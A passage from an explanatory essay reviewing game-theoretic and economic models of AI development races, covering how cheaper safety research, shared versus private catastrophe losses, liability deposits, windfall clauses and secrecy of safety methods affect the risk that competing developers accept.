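It can therefore matter which systems researchers make safer. Trammell suggests that, other things being equal, they should prefer work that makes a medium-capability system safer without doing the same for a more capable one that developers are afraid to release. But he notes that developers already do a lot of safety work on systems they are about to release, so outside help might only replace it, which is a reason for the opposite choice. Another option is to combine safety work with a legal limit on capability. In the example with k = 6 and S = 10, a limit of C = 2 would raise the chance of survival from 67 to 82 percent.

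*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) offers a more hopeful result. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while outsiders raise a safety threshold at a steady rate. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. They can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing together in step with the threshold. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because keeping to the threshold then means giving up less growth.

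The size of the effect depends on how profits respond to capability. Suppose that a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 for each unit of its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 for each unit of its rival's, and that disaster occurs at a constant rate of 0.45 per period above the threshold. If the threshold advances at half the firms' top speed, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium and both firms race. If it advances at 80 percent of top speed, permanent pacing is an equilibrium and racing by both firms is not.

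The firms in this model still turn safety progress into capability, since a pacing firm advances exactly as fast as the threshold. But they run no risk, because both can see the threshold that separates safe systems from dangerous ones. In Trammell's model, the developer always accepts some risk in exchange for more capability. Which model better describes advanced AI depends largely on whether anyone can measure how much capability is safe.

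### Free safety and purchased safety

When a developer has to buy its safety, a very small share makes it ignore even a large price cut. When safety is free, a small share tends to put the developer at the performance boundary, where every improvement reduces risk. To compare the two, take the developer from the previous section, with an initial risk of 20 percent, a total harm of $5,000 billion and a price of $10 billion per unit of safety. Instead of halving the price, let outsiders give the developer one unit of safety for nothing. The table shows society's gain in billions of dollars, leaving out what outsiders spend:

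| Borne share (b) | Price of safety halves | One free unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.6 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 58.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 496.5 | 632.1 |
| 0.004 | 0 | 632.1 |

A developer with b = 0.1 was already buying 2.3 units. When it receives one free, it buys one fewer and the risk stays at 2 percent, so society gains only the $10 billion that the developer saves. A developer with b = 0.004 was buying none, so it has no spending to cut and the free unit reduces the risk from 20 to 7.4 percent. Economists call the first developer's response crowding out, and Trammell leaves it out of his model so that he can study risk compensation by itself.

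The table holds capability fixed, but letting it vary would probably widen the gap between developers that bear small and large shares of the harm. A developer that bears most of the harm may respond to free safety improvements by investing less in its own, building a more powerful system, or both.

Safety is free only if it costs nothing to adopt as well as to invent. Trammell notes that an insight about safety has no effect until the developer knows about it and applies it. At b = 0.004, the developer gains $2.5 billion from the free unit. If adopting it cost more than that in engineering time or lost performance, the developer would not use it, even though society would gain $632.1 billion.

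*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a way to make models better behaved by adding synthetic text to their existing training data. The method requires no new algorithms and appears to affect general capabilities only marginally. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to implement and reduces performance only slightly.

A developer may also adopt a safety method because it improves the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models more reliable and therefore more useful to customers, so even a company with no fear of catastrophe has reason to use it. But Trammell suggests the technique may also have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, models.

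However, developers don't always choose safety measures by cost. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that cheap techniques matter most where safety-minded staff can persuade a company to make limited sacrifices and can choose which ones. If the pressure comes from regulators or the public, the company has reason to choose whatever satisfies them, which may be an expensive measure that outsiders can easily check rather than a cheap one that nobody has asked for.

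## What if a catastrophe harms only the developer that causes it?

A lone developer that bears all the harm from its accidents makes the choices that are best for society. A developer with a rival may not, even if an accident hurts only the developer that causes it. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of this kind, in which a developer that skips safety work moves faster but may lose everything it has gained.

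### The race

Two developers compete to finish W rounds of work. In each round they earn a combined revenue r, which they divide in proportion to their speeds. A careful developer pays c per round for safety and moves at speed 1. A careless one pays nothing for safety and moves at speed s > 1, finishing in W/s rounds. The first to finish wins a prize B, and they split it if they finish together. A developer that is careless throughout has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its revenue and its prize. The setback harms nobody else, so the share of the cost that the developer bears is 1.

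The developers' average payoffs per round are:

- if both are careful, B/(2W) + r/2 − c each
- if both are careless, (1 − p) · (sB/(2W) + r/2) each
- if only one is careless, (1 − p) · (sB/W + sr/(s + 1)) for that developer and r/(s + 1) − c for the careful one

When the prize is much larger than the revenue, r and c hardly matter. Two careful developers then do better than two careless ones if

p > 1 − 1/s

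Whether developers will be careful is a separate matter. Han and colleagues assume that they tend to copy whatever earns more. Careful behaviour then spreads if it pays better on average against a rival that is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful developer wins half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer wins the whole prize and half of it respectively, which is three times as much, and it finishes s times as fast. So careful behaviour spreads only if

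p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the two boundaries are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range above 78 percent the compliance zone, where developers are careful and benefit from it. Below 33 percent is the innovation zone, where developers are careless and benefit from that. Between the two is the dilemma zone, where both developers are careless but would be better off if both were careful.

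### What cheaper safety does in each zone

The paper's own example uses c = 1, r = 4, s = 1.5, B = 10,000 and W = 100. Leaving out the chance that customers discover the carelessness, each developer's payoffs per round are:

| Setback risk (p) | Both careful | Both careless | What developers do | Gain from halving c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51.0 | 61.6 | Skip safety | 0 |
| 60% | 51.0 | 30.8 | Skip safety | 0 |
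| 90% | 51.0 | 7.7 | Pay for safety | 0.5 |

At a 60 percent risk, skipping safety raises a developer's payoff from 51 to 61 if its rival is careful, and from 0.6 to 30.8 if its rival is careless. Saving half a unit per round on safety is too small a benefit to offset these gains. Even if safety were free, the upper boundary of the dilemma zone would fall only from 77.5 to 76.6 percent. Developers between those two risk levels would gain a lot (at 77 percent, their payoff would rise from 17.7 to 52), but those in the rest of the zone would gain nothing. In the compliance zone, developers keep the money they save.

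Safety work also slows developers down. If a new method halves the speed advantage of skipping safety, so that s falls from 1.5 to 1.25, the upper boundary falls to 73 percent. Even if the advantage were tiny, the boundary would still be about 66 percent, because finishing slightly ahead wins the whole prize. It would drop to 2 percent only if careful developers could keep up completely. This sudden drop comes from the winner-takes-all rule. A partial improvement would probably help more in a contest like the one Jensen and colleagues use, where a developer's chance of winning rises gradually with its performance.

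Revenue matters more in a long race. If W is a million rounds, the prize is worth almost nothing per round by comparison. For developers that are either always careful or always careless, halving c then lowers the risk at which careful behaviour spreads, from 64 to 41 percent.

### Why the dilemma remains

As in the two-company contract, a developer that bears all the harm still ignores the prize it takes from its rival. At a 60 percent risk, a developer that turns careless against a careful rival gains 10 per round, while the rival loses about 50. If the two had agreed to split the prize equally regardless of who finished first, turning careless against a careful rival would yield about 31 instead of 51, and the developer would have no reason to do it.

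More competitors make the problem worse, because one careless developer can beat all the careful ones. With five developers, the dilemma zone runs from 33 to 94 percent. These results assume that every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated networks in which a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Carelessness was much less common in these networks, which suggests that regulators might achieve a lot by influencing a few well-connected companies.

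In the innovation zone, a rule that forced developers to be careful would leave them worse off. At a 20 percent risk, their payoff would fall from 61.6 to 51. This result depends heavily on how much reaching the prize sooner is worth in the model. Payoffs are averages per round, so a developer that wins the same prize in 67 rounds instead of 100 counts as earning about 50 percent more. If we compare totals over a single race instead, carelessness benefits both developers only when the risk is below about 0.7 percent, and the dilemma zone runs from there to about 66 percent.

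### How people play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of this race on people. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a participant chose Safe, which moved the company one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The company in front won 100 points, worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

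Two participants who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each at the lowest maximum risk, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. Yet from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0, 55.8 and 56.4 percent of the time, respectively.

The researchers had planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups, and they found no significant difference. They added the 10 percent group after seeing how people behaved, and it took significantly more risks than the other two. Participants' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played.

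The participants' Unsafe choices may have been reasonable. Against a rival that always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe step wins the whole prize instead of half. In a nine-round race with a maximum catastrophe risk of 90 percent, that step carries a 10 percent risk but raises expected earnings from 59 points to about 99, so both players have a reason to take it.

Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival had just done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high in one of the statistical models. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe next, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned either analysis, and they warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

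### How language models play it

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven language models with the same participants. It reports how often five of the models chose Unsafe at each maximum risk. The human figures come from the original experiment and leave out the first round.

| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5 nano |
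|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 58% | 12% |
| 60% | 56% | 80% | 72% | 71% | 50% | 15% |
| 90% | 56% | 70% | 54% | 63% | 57% | 15% |

The Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as their own potential losses grew, while the two GPT models' choices hardly changed. Claude Opus 5's choices changed the most, from almost always Unsafe at the lowest risk to almost never Unsafe at the highest. GPT-5.4 nano came closest to the human average, but people differed from one another far more than copies of any one model did.

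The results are weak evidence about how a company would respond to bearing more of its own losses. Each figure for the models comes from only 20 players, and it isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Rewording the prompt to describe the company's executive as highly risk-seeking instead of highly cautious raised the Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way.

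### Why keep a safety method secret?

When a setback hurts only the developer that suffers it, its rivals may benefit. Han and colleagues leave this out, since a careful developer in their model gets no prize even if its careless rival fails. Suppose instead that the survivor takes the whole prize, worth 100, and that two equally fast developers each have an independent 60 percent risk of a setback. One of them discovers a method that cuts the risk to 30 percent at no cost.

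If the discoverer keeps the method to itself, it can expect 56 and its rival 26. If it gives the method away, each can expect 45.5. Sharing raises their combined payoff by 9 but costs the discoverer 10.5. It would do better to sell the method for anything between 10.5 and 19.5, which would leave both better off, though it may be hard to convince a buyer that a method works without revealing it. (If a setback at either company also hurt the other, the discoverer would have more reason to share.)

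The same incentive appears in ordinary product markets. In Tsoy's model, a firm's profit rises when its rivals' costs rise, including what they lose through safety accidents, and the effect is stronger when their products are more alike. Suppose two firms each have unit costs equal to 40 percent of the highest price any customer would pay, and one finds a safety method that cuts its costs to 30 percent. By Tsoy's formula, giving the method to the other firm would reduce the discoverer's profit by about 9 percent if the products are moderately similar and 20 percent if they are close substitutes.

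*On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from several accounts that leading AI companies leave some of their safety work unpublished, but treats their motives as much less certain. It quotes a former OpenAI employee who wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work wasn't published. It also cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The clearest evidence of a competitive motive comes from the self-driving car industry, where people interviewed by Sandhaus and colleagues treated safety knowledge as a private advantage and were reluctant to share crash data.

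Companies may have many other reasons for not sharing safety research. Writing papers takes time, and some safety methods would also help a rival build more capable systems. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) adds that publishing some defences could teach attackers how to defeat them. Companies also worry that cooperating with competitors will bring antitrust trouble, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). But they do publish important work, such as constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model against a written set of principles. According to the LessWrong post, an Anthropic employee said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything.

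### Which real harms are private?

The nearest real examples are product failures that drive customers away, as with the unreliable coding assistant, and failed training runs that waste a company's own computing power. Many everyday failures fit only partly. If the chatbot in Tsoy's travel agency example gives unqualified legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers, but the customer who follows the advice may suffer too.

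The risk of losing customers can give companies a strong reason to be careful when they compete for steady revenue. In Han and colleagues' model, customers may find out about a developer's carelessness in any round, in which case the developer loses that round's revenue and a careful rival gets all of it. If the chance of discovery is 50 percent, always being careful beats always being careless in the million-round race, even with no risk of a setback. The same chance makes almost no difference in the hundred-round race, because the revenue from a few lost rounds is trivial next to the prize. A company that thinks it is close to a decisive lead in AI may therefore care much less about an unreliable product than one that expects to sell subscriptions for decades.

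## Does a loss shared by every competitor restrain the race?

A disaster that ruins every competitor gives them all a reason to prevent it, whereas an accident that ruins only the company that caused it may profit its rivals. Economists who have modelled such races disagree about whether competitors become more careful as the shared disaster gets worse.

### Why every team cuts safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

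A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and losing the race is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable it or its rivals are. If a team lowers s slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s · e. The cut does harm only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance, at

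s = μ/(e · n)

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Since every team makes the same cut, none of them gets ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues set the payoff from a disaster to zero, so e depends partly on how bad the disaster is. If winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing and a disaster gives every team a payoff of −D, then e is 100/(100 + D). With two teams and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75 percent if D is 0, 50 percent if D is 100 and zero if D is 300. A larger shared loss therefore makes teams more careful in this model.

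A shared loss can also make cheaper safety more effective. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a higher μ means teams sacrifice less of their score for a given level of safety. If a new method halves that sacrifice, μ in effect doubles from 0.5 to 1. The chance of disaster then falls from 75 to 50 percent when D is 0, and from 50 percent to zero when D is 100. The teams can't respond by building something more capable, because the model fixes their capabilities in advance.

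### A loss that cancels out

Tan reaches the opposite conclusion about deterrence. In his model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share S. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are:

- for the leader, (1 − S) · π · V − (1 − π) · D − I
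- for the follower, S · π · V − (1 − π) · D

A player would rather lead than follow once the first payoff is larger than the second. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π) · D, is the same in both, so it cancels. The players are indifferent when

V = I/((1 − 2S) · π)

and they race to deploy as soon as V is higher than that.

For example, suppose I is 10, π is 80 percent, D is 100 and S is zero. The players then race once V exceeds 12.5. If V is 20, the leader can expect −14 and the follower −20, so each would rather lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Leading has a positive payoff only if V is above 37.5. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 37.5 the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the top of this range rises to 262.5 but the bottom stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe doesn't delay deployment.

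Here b is one half, but a player suffers half of the harm whichever player causes the catastrophe. Deploying first therefore adds nothing to its expected loss, and it behaves as if b were zero.

A larger shared loss can even speed up the race if each player thinks its own system is the safer one. Suppose a player believes its system is 90 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 80 percent. With D at 100, deploying first lowers the player's expected loss by 10. This offsets the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy at any positive V. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of several AI company leaders, and infers that a smaller disaster, often called a warning shot, might accelerate the race.

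Tan offers two remedies. One is a liability that only the player who deploys an unsafe system pays. In the example, the two players together gain from deployment only if V is above 62.5, and a liability of 200, or 2D, makes them wait until V reaches that level. The liability has to equal the harm to both players, even though the leader already suffers D itself, because that D doesn't affect its decision. A liability of 100 would raise the threshold only to 37.5.

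Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so Tan proposes that developers deposit the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The penalty in the equations applies to systems that turn out to be unsafe, whereas this one applies to uncertified systems, so it deters unsafe deployment only as well as the certificates separate safe systems from unsafe ones. Tan concedes that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but even a smaller deposit would delay deployment somewhat.

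The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower gets 40 percent of V, the players again wait until V reaches 62.5, and if it gets half, neither has a reason to go first. Bova and colleagues study a similar agreement, a "windfall clause", in the Armstrong model. If the teams know each other's capabilities, e is 1 and the leading team is 0.3 ahead of the next, the leader chooses a safety level of 30 percent. If all the teams also promise to give away half of any winnings, and value money given to good causes at 80 percent of money they keep, safety rises to 54 percent. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.49, and the second team's rises from zero to 0.22. Bova and colleagues suggest that the promise should bind only once every competitor has signed.

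Cheaper safety helps in Tan's model even without these remedies. If better methods raise π from 80 to 90 percent, the players race once V exceeds 11.1 instead of 12.5, so they deploy slightly sooner. But their combined expected loss at that threshold falls from 40 to 20. Fear of the catastrophe wasn't restraining the players, so they don't lose a restraint when it becomes less likely.

### The most eager competitor sets the risk

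In Tan's model, players choose only when to deploy. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) lets developers choose how tightly to restrict their systems. Looser restrictions make a system stronger, but if any developer loosens them past an unknown threshold, a catastrophe hits every developer. The risk therefore depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone has chosen.

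A developer with tighter restrictions than a rival can loosen them to match without adding any risk. So in equilibrium all developers choose the same restrictions, even if some fear a catastrophe far more than others. Whether they can keep restrictions at a given level depends on the developer that values winning most, since it has the most to gain from loosening them further.

The risk also depends on how much a small advantage improves a developer's chance of winning. A system that is 10 percent stronger than its only rival might win 57 percent of the time in a mild contest and 95 percent of the time in a decisive one. In Polborn's example, the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen. If there are two developers and the more eager one values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, his formula gives a risk of 6.7 percent in the mild contest and 42 percent in the decisive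 one. If the contest is decisive enough, every developer drops its restrictions completely, however small the prize is compared with the loss.

Short of that extreme, a larger loss does reduce the risk. Doubling the loss in the mild contest cuts the risk from 6.7 to 3.5 percent. These figures describe the best equilibrium, but there is always another in which nobody restricts anything, because a developer can't reduce the risk by holding back when a rival has already dropped every restriction. Polborn suggests that developers would avoid this outcome if they moved in turn and could see each other's choices.

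In his example, safety research doesn't lower the equilibrium risk, because that risk doesn't depend on how dangerous each level of looseness is. If a new method halves the danger at every level, the developers loosen their restrictions until the risk is back at 6.7 percent. They gain nothing from their stronger systems, since each still wins half the time.

However, this changes once developers have no restrictions left to drop. Suppose a completely unrestricted system has a 30 percent risk, and a new method halves it. In the decisive contest, both developers were already building unrestricted systems, so the risk falls to 15 percent. In the mild contest, the risk stays at 6.7 percent. Cheaper safety therefore helps most where competition is strongest, for the same reason that it helps when Trammell's lone developer has reached the limit of useful capability.

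### When danger makes firms slow down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives more reason to hope that a shared loss can restrain a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms risk disaster only above a rising safety threshold, and they can adjust their speed at any time and respond to each other.

Take the same profit rates as before (plus 2 for a firm's own capability, minus 1 for its rival's), with the threshold rising at half the firms' top speed and a constant disaster rate above it. If firms base their choices only on the current capabilities and threshold, there are three possibilities:

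- If the disaster rate is below 0.5 per period, both firms race, and lasting restraint is impossible.
- If it is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing (advancing together with the threshold) are equilibria.
- If it is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The limits come from what a firm gives up by slowing down. If both firms slow to half speed, each loses some of its own growth but suffers less from its rival's, for a net loss of 0.5. Slowing down together is therefore worthwhile when the disaster rate is above 0.5. A firm that slows down alone loses 1, so at rates between 0.5 and 1 it races if it expects its rival to. Above 1, a firm with a lead gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing, because there is no danger until the rival catches up.

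In this model, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms counted any of the losses to society, pacing would be easier to sustain and both would always race under fewer conditions. So a larger b would help restrain the race here, whereas in Tan's model the players' own losses have no effect.

Faster safety progress lowers both limits, which favours pacing. If the threshold rises at 80 percent of top speed, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4. With a constant disaster rate, both limits approach zero as safety progress approaches top speed, so racing stops being an equilibrium.

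But racing can survive if the danger starts at zero and grows with the distance above the threshold. With the same profits and a discount rate of 3 per period, racing remains an equilibrium no matter how close safety progress comes to top speed, as long as the disaster rate rises by less than 4 for each unit above the threshold. When safety progress is close to top speed, racing firms pull ahead of the threshold so slowly that the danger hardly affects their discounted profits. Disaster is still certain eventually, but faster safety progress delays it. If the disaster rate rises by 3 per unit, the chance of disaster reaches 50 percent after about one period when the threshold moves at half of top speed, and after about seven when it moves at 99 percent.

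Some safety research instead favours racing, because it makes exceeding the threshold less deadly without changing the threshold. If the threshold moves at half of top speed and a method cuts a constant disaster rate from 1.2 to 0.4, firms that were pacing with no risk will start to race.

Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. When each firm sees its rival's capability only after a delay, a cheater can build a lasting lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

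### Can one developer's restraint change the total risk?

The models' results differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what happens if one developer holds back. In Tan's model, the other player deploys instead and the danger is the same, whereas in the pacing equilibrium the other firm also holds back and there is no danger. A real developer has to judge whether holding back would change the total risk or only who causes the disaster.

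*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simple game that contains both possibilities. Two developers each decide whether to build a superintelligent AI, and if both build, each has an equal chance of finishing first. Suppose that the winner gains 10 at the loser's expense, but there is a 20 percent chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe for both. A developer's expected payoffs are:

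| Rival's choice | Developer's choice | Catastrophe costs each 90 | Catastrophe costs each 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds | Builds | −18 | −180 |
| Builds | Waits | −26 | −188 |
| Waits | Builds | −10 | −172 |
| Waits | Waits | 0 | 0 |

If the rival builds, Tan's cancellation applies, and the developer gains 8 by building too, whether the catastrophe costs 90 or 900. If the rival waits, the developer loses 10 by building when the catastrophe costs 90, and 172 when it costs 900.

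When a catastrophe costs 90, a developer should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 44 percent likely to wait. When the catastrophe costs 900, a 5 percent chance is enough. The size of the shared loss matters unless the developer is certain its rival will go ahead.

The post argues that the AI race is more like a stag hunt, where each side prefers to wait if the other waits, than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side prefers to build regardless of what the other does. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a stag hunt once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. A commenter objected that leaders might value winning much more than this, for instance because they hope superintelligence would let them live far longer. That would raise the threshold.

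Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar result in a 2025 model for the research organisation RAND, in which restraint is stable if the loss from a misaligned AGI would exceed the first mover's gain. Tan replies that their model covers the choice to start a race, whereas his covers players whose rival is already racing. Dziuda describes the situation of such players in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school. A catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out, she says, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". In the model she built with Bueno de Mesquita and Polborn, though, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly leads its rivals to slow down too.

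Many real cases fall between these extremes. In Gan's model, for instance, each lab adds some danger by moving faster, so the prospect of a shared catastrophe partly deters it from racing.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange between two AI company leaders at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Such statements are easy to make, but they suggest that both men see the race as a stag hunt.

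The paper then models firms that don't know whether a rival is willing to stop at all. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster. At high levels, two firms that are both willing to stop rarely race forever. Faster monitoring can make matters worse at first, because it tempts each firm to keep going until it sees the other stop.

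The effect of cheaper safety also depends on whether developers are holding back. In the LessWrong game with a loss of 90, suppose a new method cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 8 percent. If both developers were already building, each one's expected payoff rises from −18 to −7.2. If both were waiting, each had a payoff of 0, but building alone now has an expected payoff of 2, so waiting is no longer an equilibrium. Both build, and each one's expected payoff falls to −7.2.

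### Why give a safety method to a rival?

When a setback hurt only the developer that suffered it, giving away a safety method helped a rival survive and take the prize. A shared loss can reverse the incentive to withhold the method. Suppose again that two equally fast developers compete for a prize of 100, each with a 60 percent risk of failure, and that one discovers a free method that cuts the risk to 30 percent. This time only the winner's failure matters, and it makes both developers lose 100.

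The discoverer's expected payoff is −10 if it keeps the method to itself and 5 if it shares it, because with the method the rival still wins half the time but is half as likely to ruin them both. The discoverer would even pay its rival up to 15 to adopt the method. It would also share if that made the rival more likely to win, as long as the discoverer's chance of winning stayed above about 29 percent.

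The discoverer no longer has a reason to share if the rival uses the method to build a more capable system with the same 60 percent risk. The discoverer is then in as much danger as before and more likely to lose the race. The same problem arises with methods that directly improve capability. A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* gives the example of scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check) and doubts that labs will want to publish such work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* describes research on the inner workings of models as relatively unproblematic to publish.

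The most dangerous rival may also ignore the method. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that without regulation, cautious labs adopt new safety standards and slow down, while reckless labs don't and pull ahead. This is a reason to start by sharing the methods that slow labs down least. A reckless lab gains no advantage by refusing a method that doesn't slow it down, and in Polborn's model that lab determines everyone's risk.

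Companies still have other reasons for secrecy when a loss is shared. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives reputation as another possible motive, and suggests that organisations like the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could help pass research between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* reports that Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination antitrust law permits.

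Sharing could also make the race less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by exchanging technologies and discoveries, and a Lawfare article argues that collaboration gives each lab a stake in the others' safety.

A developer that would gladly share a safety method may still spend too little on finding one. In the example, discovering and sharing the method raises each developer's expected payoff from −40 to 5. The discoverer would therefore pay up to 45 for the research, although it is worth 90 to the two developers combined, and more in total if a catastrophe would also hurt outsiders. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that governments could require AI companies to buy insurance from an insurer they jointly own, which would in effect make them share the cost of safety research.

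## How much of a safety improvement survives competition?

Competition may cancel a safety improvement or leave most of it in place. In Polborn's example, developers loosen their restrictions until the risk returns to its original level. In Tan's model, players deploy only slightly sooner, so most of the improvement remains. Gan's model falls between the two because labs respond to better safety research by speeding up, but only up to a limit.

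### What a month of delay costs

The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. A lab that does more capability research finishes sooner, which leaves it less time for safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous.

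The baseline assumes that three labs each put half of their computing power into capability research, that the takeoff period lasts 18 months and that the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan takes the duration and the risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the competition so that racing labs choose to put in half. From this baseline, the model calculates how the risk changes when the labs' incentives or their safety research change.

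Let V be the amount by which cumulative hazard (the monthly risks of catastrophe added together) falls if all N labs finish a month later. If only one lab delays, the hazard falls by V/N, because that lab is one of N sources of danger. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, so they all benefit equally from the reduction, and the lab that delays gets 1/N of the benefit. Its borne share is therefore 1/N, counting only losses within the industry.

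Delay has two costs for a lab. It receives its payoff a month later, which costs it the discount rate r, and it falls behind in the contest for a prize. The cost of falling behind depends on κ, which measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π, the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. For equal labs it comes to κ(N − 1)π/N. A lab that is racing therefore accepts another month of delay only if

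V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

or, multiplying by N,

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Without a contest, the hurdle is Nr. Under a common rule that sets the same pace for every lab, it is only r, because all the labs slow down together and none loses ground. Gan also removes the hazard externality alone, so that each lab still competes for the prize but counts the full danger that its own speed adds. With r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half, the results are:

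| Case | Hurdle for V | Per month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, no hazard externality | r + κ(N − 1)π/N | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | Nr | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | r | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Making each lab count the whole industry's loss from a catastrophe, instead of a third of it, cuts the risk by 42 percentage points when labs compete for a prize, but by only 6 when there is no prize. A lab that counts a third of the loss will accept three times as much risk for the same private gain. Competing for the prize makes that gain much larger, so counting only a third of the loss raises the risk more.

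### Better safety research in a race

Gan then varies the "safety yield", which is how much knowledge a month of safety research adds. A higher yield is a form of cheaper safety. The table compares the risk if the labs stay at 50 percent research with the risk after they adjust their speed.

| Safety yield | Risk at unchanged speed | Racing: capability research | Racing: risk | No contest: risk | Common rule: risk |
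|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% | 11.8% | 5.8% |
| 25% higher | 63.0% | 61% | 66.1% | 9.9% | 4.9% |
| 50% higher | 51.1% | 78% | 59.1% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Doubled | 31.6% | 95% | 44.0% | 7.1% | 3.5% |

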